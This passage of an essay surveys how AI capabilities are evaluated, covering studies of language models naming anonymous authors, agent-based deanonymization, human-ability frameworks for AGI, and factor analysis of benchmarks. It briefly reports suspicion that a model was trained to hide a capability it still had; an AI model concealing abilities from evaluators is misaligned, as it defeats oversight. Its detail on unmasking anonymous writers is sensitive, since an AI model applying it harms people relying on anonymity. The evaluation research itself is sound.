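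Some commenters thought that Anthropic had trained the model to hide what it could still do. Others thought that the skill had declined as a side effect of another change in training. Refusals and bad guesses would be expected in either case, so the reports don't show which explanation is right. One commenter noticed that some of the failures were suspiciously close, with the model naming the right profession or company and then giving up. An evaluator who began with Opus 4.8 and took its answers at face value would have concluded that the skill was absent.

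### One text and one question

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) replaced the anecdotes with a large measurement, dated 1 December. They give the model a single text and ask it to name the author as precisely as it can, even if unsure, and to give its evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model has no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples.

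A model might already have read a text with its author's name attached, so the researchers used only private or recent writing, a total of 18,677 texts. Most were reviews for ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers judge papers anonymously, and the organisers never published the reviews or the reviewers' identities. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had been the conference's programme co-chair, so he ran the experiments on these reviews himself and did not share the reviews with his colleagues.

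| Model | Share of 15,136 ICML reviews attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% |

A random guess among the 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time. These figures allow for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scores 50%. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its score rose to 76% when Daumé gave it the conference's public list of reviewers. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

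The recent texts were all published after the models' training text ended. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 78% of reviews in the *Nature* family of journals, a co-author for 46% of language-technology papers, and the username for 31% of Reddit comments. It also identified who wrote all 15 stories by writers with more than a million ratings on the book site Goodreads. It did better on longer stories, naming the writer for 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

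Fable 5.2 was usually underconfident. On the public texts, its average stated confidence was 17%, but it was right 27% of the time. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, unlike Ben's in the earlier example. It gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, compared with about 7% of the others. Someone trying to unmask a critic could therefore ignore the low-confidence answers and rely on the rest.

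#### Familiar and unfamiliar writers

A model's success at recognising who wrote a text depends mostly on how much of that person's writing it has probably read. Outsiders can't search the companies' training text, so Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its success better than the number of posts a user had written did.

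Familiarity also determines how much a model gains from reasoning for longer. The table shows Fable 5.2's accuracy on a separate set of Reddit comments.

| Familiarity with the account | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% |
| A little | 8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 70% | 85% |
| High | 88% | 89% |

The second row is based on only about 19 accounts, so the exact gain is uncertain. Still, an evaluator who tested only the cheapest setting would have thought these people were nearly safe from being identified.

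People who publish little are mostly safe from this method for now. Fable 5.2 identified 2% of Reddit users who had not posted in the same forum during the previous year, and 4% of authors without a Goodreads profile. The ICML result is a poor guide to the general population because machine-learning researchers publish a great deal online, much of it in the kind of technical prose they use in reviews.

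#### Style or subject?

Reviewers are easier to identify when they cite their own papers. Among the public journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who did this and 17% of those who did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such citations, so these citations can't explain most of the correct identifications.

The model might also infer the author from the topic. To test this, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers and asked for two researchers who worked on the problem. It named an author for 12% of the papers, compared with 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text and the usual question about who wrote it. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, also found that titles and abstracts reveal a lot. Their models picked a paper's author from five experts in the field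 more efficiently than people did, apparently by recognising how the author frames problems.

To test how much style contributes, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of each text while keeping its meaning. On a set of private reviews from six people, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15% for the two models they tested, so wording mattered a good deal. On papers, Opus 5.5 fell only from 35% to 31%, so it relied mostly on content there. Models do have the broad skill of recognising who wrote a text, but these results don't isolate the narrower ability that *Truesight* set out to measure, which is inferring the author from style alone.

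If the skill comes from learning to predict what particular people write, a model should also be able to imitate the people it recognises. Given only a username and forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users. A fresh run of the model then tried to name the user from each imitation. It succeeded at least once for 45% of the accounts it knew well and had identified from real comments. It never succeeded for accounts that were neither familiar nor identified. No human readers judged the imitations, so they may be less convincing to people.

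Models can recognise machine authors too. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fable 5.2 did slightly better on those three, but named the right company for only 35% of texts by models from eight other developers. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, to Claude, which fits reports that Kimi K3's developer had trained models on Claude's output.

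### Recognition and detective work

Ten months earlier, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) examined a different question, whether a model could find a person when it was free to search the web.

Researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. A model summarised everything each person had posted, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for someone who matched the summary, for one to four dollars a person. It identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the others.

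This 67% is not comparable with the 55% for ICML. The agent had facts from a person's whole posting history, such as jobs, cities and interests, and could look them up. Desai and colleagues' models had only one text and what they had learned in training. Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on content and thought a skilled human investigator would notice the same signals, so they saw the change as one of cost. They also warned that people who link their accounts openly are easier to find than people who try to hide.

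Either test alone would give a false sense of safety. Someone with little public presence may be unknown to the model but easy to find by searching, and someone who reveals no personal facts may still have a recognisable writing style.

### Whether developers test for it

The risk categories in Google's and OpenAI's frameworks do not include identifying people from their writing. The skill could help with harmful manipulation, which is one of Google's categories, but a test of persuasion would not detect it. Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 4.6 apparently mentions one case in which the model recognised a native Russian speaker from six plain English words, but this is an observation like Goodall's rather than a measurement of the skill.

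All the measurements described here came from journalists, bloggers and researchers working outside developers' release tests. Developers may well test for the skill privately. They almost certainly know about it, since Lermen's team included a researcher from Anthropic and Desai's included one from Google DeepMind. Desai and colleagues also told Anthropic and OpenAI about their results before publishing.

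Refusals offer little protection, and they complicate testing. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Anthropic's coding program, but for only 14 when they sent the same comments through the developer API. Testing only through the coding program could therefore make the model look much safer than it is.

### An old field

Scholars have long had a name for this skill, authorship attribution. In 1964, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a statistical study of who wrote the disputed *Federalist Papers*. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) describes a program that ranked possible authors of three anonymous blog posts. Its first choice was right 20% of the time, even though it was designed to ignore the topic.

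Those programs were built for the purpose and needed writing samples from each candidate. As recently as 2023, jefftk had to write his own code to match anonymous accounts within one small community. GPT-4 surprised people because it was a general model and did this without any such preparation. An evaluator could have found the skill on a list of standard problems in text analysis, so it was closer to a named but untested skill than to an unnamed one.

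*Beyond Memorization* points out that privacy researchers had concentrated on whether a model would repeat personal information from its training text. Testing for that is sensible, but it cannot show whether a model recognises the author of a new text. Piaget's mountain problem had a similar gap, as it missed the children who could not follow a false belief.

The wider idea of truesight is harder to turn into a list because it includes the writer's mood, their motives, and even whether they are testing the model. Each test so far has measured a trait that its designer thought of. Gwern's *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* instead proposes measuring everything the model infers about the author, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Researchers could compare many texts by one person on different topics and treat the features that stay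 constant as the model's picture of the author.

Researchers could then force the model to use the wrong author's features and measure how much worse it predicts the text. That drop in performance would show how much all the model's guesses about the author help its predictions. They could then tell the model the author's age, sex and location, and see how much of the drop disappears. The rest would come from inferences that nobody had listed. This is only a proposal, and tampering with a model's internal activity might damage its predictions for unrelated reasons. But it is one of the few ideas for measuring how much an evaluation misses without first naming what it misses.

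### Nearly three years to a proper test

GPT-4's base model could recognise who wrote a text by the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Weaker forms of the skill appeared earlier. One researcher recalled an informal test from about the end of 2022 in which GPT-3 identified who wrote roughly 10% of new tweets from accounts with large followings.

The term "authorship attribution" is decades older than any language model. It is less clear when people first used "truesight" for this skill. Gwern (2023) began collecting links on the subject in *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* in October of that year, but he may have added the title later. The word was certainly in use by early 2024, when the stories about Drexler and the programmer appeared and Janus published the probabilities for Gwern and Barnes.

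In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested how well models infer personal traits. No large test of whether models could name an author from a single text used private writing and controlled for topic until December 2026, almost three years after Janus's report, although anyone with a chat account had been able to try it for years.

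## Test suites drawn from lists of human abilities

Authorship attribution was already a standard problem in text analysis. Psychologists have much longer lists of skills to test, because they have been cataloguing human abilities for over a century. Several research groups have recently used these lists to look for abilities that AI tests leave out.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can match people in all the important areas of cognition. The paper's framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, generation (producing text, speech or actions) and executive functions (such as planning and suppressing a habit). The other two, problem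 solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. An appendix splits the ten into narrower abilities, from judging depth to negotiating.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing an AI system in three steps:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. Keep the tasks private, so that no model can have trained on them, and have an outside party check them.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
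3. For each faculty, work out what share of these people the system outperforms.

If 1,000 people take the attention tasks and the system outscores 380 of them, it is at the 38th percentile for attention. The full profile has ten such percentiles, one for each faculty, so high scores in some don't hide a weakness in another.

Private tasks would help with the problem that models have already read about the Sally-Anne test. Varied formats might have revealed earlier that GPT-3 could do sums it got wrong when it had to answer immediately. But the framework is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which includes theory of mind, even though psychologists had named theory of mind and metacognition about fifty years earlier. The accompanying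 announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of these four faculties and of executive functions.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already used a different list, made up of ten areas worth up to ten points each. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

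| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 while being unable to store any new memory.

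The scores also depend on which tests are used to measure an ability. GPT-4 gets no points for theory of mind in *A Definition of AGI*, although Strachan and colleagues found that it did about as well as people on false-belief tests. In the paper's sample question, a shopper picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

The ten areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, which many intelligence tests follow. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, used on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge. His student John Horn extended this to nine or ten broad abilities. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores using factor analysis, which infers abilities from how scores on different tests rise and fall together. In 1993 he published a hierarchy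 with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

McGrew (2023) reports in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that Richard Woodcock, who designed intelligence tests, got Horn and Carroll to accept the joint name in 1999 because teams working on two commercial tests needed a common term. Horn and Carroll still disagreed about general intelligence, which Horn considered a statistical abstraction and Carroll thought might reflect something biological. Both came to dislike the name because it implied that they agreed. McGrew, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

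Critics have called the evidence for CHC circular, because test designers built tests around the theory and then used the scores to confirm it. McGrew accepts this for the early years, but cites a later analysis of six sets of tests that supported the theory's classification of 65 out of 66 tests. This is good evidence that the existing tests are classified correctly, but it doesn't show that the theory's list of abilities is complete, because factor analysis cannot find an ability that none of the tests required.

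Carroll's data were published between 1925 and 1987. According to *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, they came from 19 countries, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Psychologists proposed emotional intelligence in 1990, and *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* describes how it was later found to fit CHC as another broad ability. CHC therefore had the same kind of gap as an AI evaluation suite until somebody wrote tests for emotional intelligence.

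### What developers were testing in 2025

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, surveyed the tests that developers report. They collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and sorted them by the mental functions they probe. For this they used a scheme that ranks functions by how far AI has mastered them:

| Level | Progress in AI | Examples |
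|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Language comprehension, face recognition |
| 2 | Partial | Planning, logical reasoning, working memory |
| 3 | Rarely explored | Cognitive flexibility, theory of mind, self-reflection |

Each benchmark's level was the highest level of any function it was designed to test. Almost all were at level 2. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires cognitive flexibility to work out puzzle rules the model has never seen, and τ²-bench, which requires social reasoning to cooperate with users in simulated customer support.

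A language model, GPT-5.2, did the sorting. Mineault and colleagues ran it 50 times to see whether its answers were stable, but this would not reveal a mistake that it made every time. The scheme also partly determines the result, because Level 3 contains functions that AI researchers have rarely explored, and few benchmarks would be expected to test them. Developers may also run tests that they don't report at launch. The survey is still useful as a list of specific omissions, such as inhibitory control and lifelong learning.

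A larger survey found a similar imbalance in research papers. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) used several AI models to label 15,934 papers about language models according to 14 areas and 91 narrower skills from human cognitive science. Reasoning and the understanding of meaning each featured in more than a fifth of the papers, but six areas each featured in fewer than 2%. In each of ten areas, at least 90% of the papers covered the same narrow skill. An area can therefore look well studied when researchers have mostly examined one part of it, as when they used Piaget's mountain problem to represent all of perspective-taking.

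All the neglected abilities in these surveys are named but untested. Mineault and colleagues write that they are "dark to the instruments of AI, not to science." Finding them is worthwhile, and much easier than finding an unnamed skill, because someone only has to compare a list of known abilities with a list of tested ones.

The surveys are also better at exposing weaknesses than hidden strengths. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to write an app for practising simple chess endings. The models could program a board with draggable pieces, but they often set up impossible positions. In a separate session, Anthropic's coding program repeated the same failing approach after being told about its errors. Mineault and colleagues attribute this to poor metacognition and flexibility, which people rely on to notice and correct their mistakes. A list of human abilities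 is well suited to explaining such failures, but a safety assessor also needs to know what a model can do that people can't.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect to find "cognitive processes in these artificial systems that humans do not possess", but leave methods for identifying them to later versions of the framework.

### Where author recognition would go

Skills from the earlier cases provide a simple check on the two lists.

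| Skill | Google DeepMind's framework | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Part of social cognition | Part of on-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition | One of the ten faculties | No entry |
| Finding obstacles by their echoes | No entry | No entry |
| Recognising who wrote a text | No entry | No entry |

The gap for metacognition shows how much a test suite's coverage depends on the choice of list. *A Definition of AGI* gives points for the related skill of avoiding invented facts, but a model could invent fewer facts by knowing more, without getting better at judging when it is wrong. Both lists omit echolocation, even though people can do it. Google DeepMind's list includes judging where a sound comes from, but Thaler and Norman found that training in echolocation did not improve that ability.

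Google DeepMind's list comes very close to including author recognition. Its hearing section includes speaker identification, the ability to recognise individual speakers. Burnell and colleagues also added a section on text, although people have no direct equivalent, since they take in text through their eyes or fingers and a language model receives it as tokens. This section covers telling symbols apart, splitting text into words, and understanding language and code, but not recognising who wrote the text. The minimum standard is to understand text as well as a human reader would, which a model could meet without knowing who the writer was.

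Psychologists haven't settled where recognising people belongs in a list of human abilities. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* considers face processing as a possible new broad ability in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, while *Reflections and New Perspectives on Face Cognition as a Specific Socio-Cognitive Ability* places it among the social abilities.

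Author recognition may just combine remembering what people have written, understanding language and inferring the likeliest explanation, all of which are on Google DeepMind's list. But even if someone thought to test the combination, comparing models with humans would be of little use, because hardly any adult in a representative sample could tell who wrote an anonymous conference review. A model that named 5% of the authors and one that named 55% would both be close to the 100th percentile, although the second is a much greater threat to anonymity.

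### The case for human lists, and the bias they bring

Using a list of human abilities lets evaluators compare models' scores with people's, which makes the scores meaningful. Hou and colleagues' figure for language models' stated confidence, for example, would be hard to interpret if people had not answered the same questions. Psychologists have also spent decades learning how tests of these abilities go wrong, and evaluators can borrow their controls. Someone who has collected 37 benchmarks also needs something to compare them with, such as a list of human abilities, to see what is missing.

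Other researchers argue that tests designed around people are unfair to machines. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways this can happen in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. An evaluator may overlook a secondary obstacle that stops a model from showing an ability it has, such as the question format that held back GPT-3's arithmetic. An evaluator may also dismiss a model's success because the model reached the answer differently from a person, which they call mechanistic chauvinism.

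Comparisons can be uneven in other ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging non-humans against an inflated idea of human competence. For instance, a researcher might excuse people's grammatical slips as lapses of attention but treat a model's slips as proof that it doesn't know the grammar.

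Google DeepMind's framework avoids some of these problems by testing people under the same conditions and measuring what a system achieves, regardless of method. *A Definition of AGI* is stricter about methods. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide models' lack of long-term memory by putting huge amounts of text into the prompt. They count this as a workaround because it is expensive and breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated information. Millière and Rathkopf's argument could make that judgment look like chauvinism, since a person with a good notebook also gets things done, but the method matters here because it helps predict where the model will fail.

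These biases concern abilities the evaluator already has in mind. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) raises the other problem, that human tests may miss strengths and weaknesses peculiar to language models. It recommends starting with the problem a system was built to solve and asking what abilities and biases solving it would produce, an approach Tom McCoy and colleagues proposed in 2024. For a language model, that problem is predicting the next token. McCoy and colleagues used this approach to predict weaknesses, such as worse performance on tasks that are rare in the training text.

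An evaluator could have used the same reasoning to predict author recognition before anybody saw a name appear in a draft, since knowing who is writing helps to predict the next word. But this is easy to say in hindsight, and almost any knowledge helps to predict some text. The approach suggests skills to test for but gives little indication of which ones a given model has acquired.

### What animal research would add

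People who study animals can't explain a task to their subjects or ask how they did it. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators should learn from how these researchers cope. They offer five principles:

- Design controls as if trying to prove yourself wrong.
- Vary the materials.
- Study the kinds of mistakes, as well as how many there are.
- Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about its cause.
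- Adapt the test to the subject.

The first principle comes from cases like Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to tiny, unintended movements by his owner. In a 1967 case, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample and were right more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose. Their method affects what the score means because the memorised rules would not help with new pictures. Dismissing the method just because people would do the task differently would be chauvinism.

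A draft of *Position* applies the principles to transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A is bigger than C given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. The researchers tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on increasingly unfamiliar versions of the task.

| Version | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Short question about letters | 100% |
| Animals, ranked from largest to smallest | 97% |
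| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals, ranked in the wrong order | 78% |
| Words with a hidden order, learned from feedback | 40% |

In the last version, seven words had a secret order. The model saw two words that were neighbours in that order, chose one, and was told whether it was right. It learned each pair within five attempts. When it had to choose between two words it had not seen together, such as the second and the sixth, it did no better than guessing.

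The draft concludes that GPT-4o has no general ability for transitive inference. The drop from 97% to 78% does suggest that its answers depended partly on information about animals. The last result is harder to interpret. Rats and wasps pass tests of transitive inference, but according to some theories they do so by simple reinforcement, without logic. GPT-4o may have failed because it does not learn from rewards as a rat does, or because it was not told that the words had an order.

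Separating behaviour from its cause provides useful terms. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, and biologists can call this "functional teaching" without claiming that the adults know what the pups have yet to learn. Rane and colleagues suggest "functional theory of mind" for models that pass the behavioural tests. This would be one of the intermediate terms that Zawidzki found missing in 2013.

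*CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models tests modelled on published rodent experiments. The model gets no task-specific instructions and must work out what to do from a numerical reward. This helps because an evaluator who explains a task has already told the model which skill to use. But the experiments, like transitive inference, still come from a catalogue of known abilities.

Animal researchers have also discovered abilities that nobody had listed. Spallanzani, for example, found that his blinded bats could still fly, but he could not explain how. Researchers evaluating AI models could similarly collect successes that known abilities do not explain.

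## Looking for abilities in tables of test scores

John Carroll used factor analysis on tables of test scores to infer which abilities could have produced them, without starting from a list of abilities. Researchers can do the same with language models, and an ability found this way doesn't need a name beforehand.

### From abilities to scores and back

Suppose a few hundred models take four tests, and a researcher rescales the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Factor analysis assumes that a model's scores come from a few hidden factors, plus something specific to each test:

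$$x=\Lambda f+\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ lists a model's scores and $f$ lists its levels on the factors. The matrix $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, which show how much each score rises when a factor rises by one unit. The last term, $\varepsilon$, covers whatever affects only one test, such as odd wording, luck, or a skill that no other test requires.

Psychologists developed this method for people answering questions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it with tasks in place of questions and language models in place of people. The paper describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive, so using the method doesn't require assuming that models think like people.

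In this made-up example there are two factors, reasoning and language.

| Test | Loading on reasoning | Loading on language | Variance specific to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 0.9 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Word problems | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Reading | 0 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Vocabulary | 0 | 0.7 | 0.51 |

The last column is what remains of each test's variance after subtracting the squared loadings. For word problems it is $1-0.6^2-0.5^2=0.39$.

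If the factors have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other and to the specific parts, the covariances between the tests are

$$\Sigma=\Lambda\Lambda^{\mathsf T}+\Psi$$

where $\Psi$ has the specific variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Two tests therefore correlate only if they load on the same factors. To get the correlation between word problems and reading, multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results: $0.6\times 0+0.5\times 0.8=0.40$. The other correlations follow in the same way.

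| | Logic puzzles | Word problems | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Word problems | 0.54 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Reading | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary | 0 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 1 |

The researcher has only this second table and works backwards to the first. It takes two factors to explain the correlations. A single factor that linked logic puzzles to word problems, and word problems to reading, would also link logic puzzles to reading, but that correlation is zero. With only four tests, several different sets of loadings fit equally well, so real studies use more tests.

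The calculation produces factors as unlabeled columns of numbers. The researcher then names each factor by looking at which tests load on it, so the method could in principle find an ability that nobody had thought of.

### What the table leaves out

Suppose the models also differ in a third ability, recognising who wrote a text. This adds a column $c$ to the loadings, and the covariances become $\Lambda\Lambda^{\mathsf T}+cc^{\mathsf T}+\Psi$. If none of the four tests draws on author recognition, every entry in $c$ is zero, so $cc^{\mathsf T}$ is zero too. The table of correlations is then the same as before, no matter how many models take the tests or how much they differ in the ability.

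Suppose instead that a few of the reading questions ask who probably wrote a passage, which gives the reading test a loading of 0.5 on author recognition:

$$c=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}\qquad cc^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0.25&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The only nonzero entry is the reading test's own variance. Author recognition now accounts for 0.25 of the 0.36 variance specific to that test, but no correlation changes. The researcher still finds 0.36 and can't tell how much of that variance comes from a skill and how much from luck or odd wording.

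If the vocabulary test also has a loading of 0.4 on author recognition, its correlation with reading rises from 0.56 to 0.76. This doesn't reveal a third ability, because language loadings of 0.43 for word problems, 0.93 for reading and 0.82 for vocabulary would produce almost exactly the same correlations. The researcher would probably conclude that these tests depend heavily on language. A factor usually needs at least three tests to stand out, so factor analysis can reveal an unnamed ability only if several existing tests share it.

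The models also have to differ in the ability. The ADeLe Team, who favour a rival method described below, point out that an ability shared by nearly all models of a generation explains none of the differences between their scores, so it never appears as a factor. The same is true of an ability that nearly all of them lack. This is a problem for safety testing, because a dangerous new skill may first appear in a single model.

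### One large factor

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), became feasible once there were enough capable models to compare. It covered 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards, which is unsurprising with so few models.

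In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to group 12 tests by abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the grouping didn't fit the scores. A general factor shared by all the tests, plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading, fitted much better. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also found one factor behind eight tests in Danish.

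*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks and again found one factor, with every loading above 0.76.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance |
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% of variance |
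| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance |

The first percentage leaves out the variance specific to each test, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar result on 39 benchmarks using a related method, principal component analysis. One dimension accounted for most of the scores, and the pattern left over had no obvious name. Epoch called it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. This is the closest any of these studies came to finding something unnamed, but the label only describes which models have it.

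In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one mathematics test predicts its rank on another only a little better than it predicts its rank on a test of something else.

These results support the sceptic who thinks that most unnamed skills are general abilities applied to new tasks. If one number predicts most benchmark scores, it may predict many untested skills too. But the number comes from tasks that developers already measure, many of which are alike, so it can't show whether a skill outside them would follow the same pattern.

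### Size and ancestry

Two abilities can correlate across language models even if neither helps the other, because larger models do better on almost everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged four to twelve because both increase with age. Release date has a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period.

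*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, tests whether the large general factor mostly reflects model size. It uses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles on which earlier models had done no better than the average person. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it.

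The thesis then proposes a "structured capabilities model", which changes the analysis in two ways. First, it includes each model's size as an influence on the factors. Second, it rescales the scores to allow for guessing at the bottom and perfect marks at the top. If $b$ is the score and $c$ is the score from pure guessing, the rescaled score depends on

$$\log\frac{b-c}{1-b}$$

On a two-option test, where guessing gives 50%, a rise from 95% to 99% then counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 60% to 64%.

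With both changes, the large factor split up, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The thesis concludes that the general factor was mainly a stand-in for size. I don't think its results support this, because rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same split: 41%, 37% and 14%. The factors found with both changes also still correlated with size. In another of the thesis's checks, removing the part of each score that size could predict lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of what the tasks have in common but leaves much of it unexplained.

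The new factors are at least easier to interpret. The first has its highest loadings on simple tasks such as counting objects and reading a table. The second involves detecting sarcasm and judging what caused an event. The third appears mostly in the largest models and involves keeping track of objects as people swap them. These abilities are familiar, so the analysis grouped the tasks in a new way but did not uncover a skill evaluators had missed.

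The thesis also checked whether its factors could predict results on a task left out of the analysis. Their average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, and they did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Shared ancestry is harder to correct for than size. Anyone can download an open model, train it a little more and submit the result to a public leaderboard as a new model. The leaderboard in the thesis listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures. To deal with this, Ilić and Gignac reduced an earlier set of 3,862 models to 591, while the thesis dropped only models with incomplete results. The 4,395 models left in the thesis therefore provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated people would.

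Related models can also create a factor that isn't an ability. Suppose a company trains a model on unusually large amounts of computer code and French, and other people make a hundred variants of it. All hundred will be good at both, so the scores for code and French will correlate. A researcher might then look for a skill behind both, when the correlation comes from one company's choice of training data. "Claudiness" could be a factor of this sort.

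If larger and newer models really are better at nearly everything, a general factor is still a fair summary of the models people have built so far. But it is weak evidence about whether the abilities depend on one another, and it may not hold for models built differently. Different studies have found three, one and two factors, which the ADeLe Team attributes to changing sets of models and narrow sets of tests.

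### Scales with names

One way to avoid these problems is to name the abilities first and measure each model separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces 18 scales for how much a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. The Sally-Anne test, for example, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

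GPT-4o, a language model, used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people (average correlation 0.86). The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, using only questions that don't rate higher on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change this figure, so size and ancestry can't distort it as they distort a factor.

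The ratings also predict results. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of the 15 models to predict which questions that model would get right. On kinds of task the programs had not seen, their average AUROC was about 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most useful rating measured how much a question requires someone to know what they do and don't know. This is part of metacognition, which has no entry of its own in *A Definition of AGI*.

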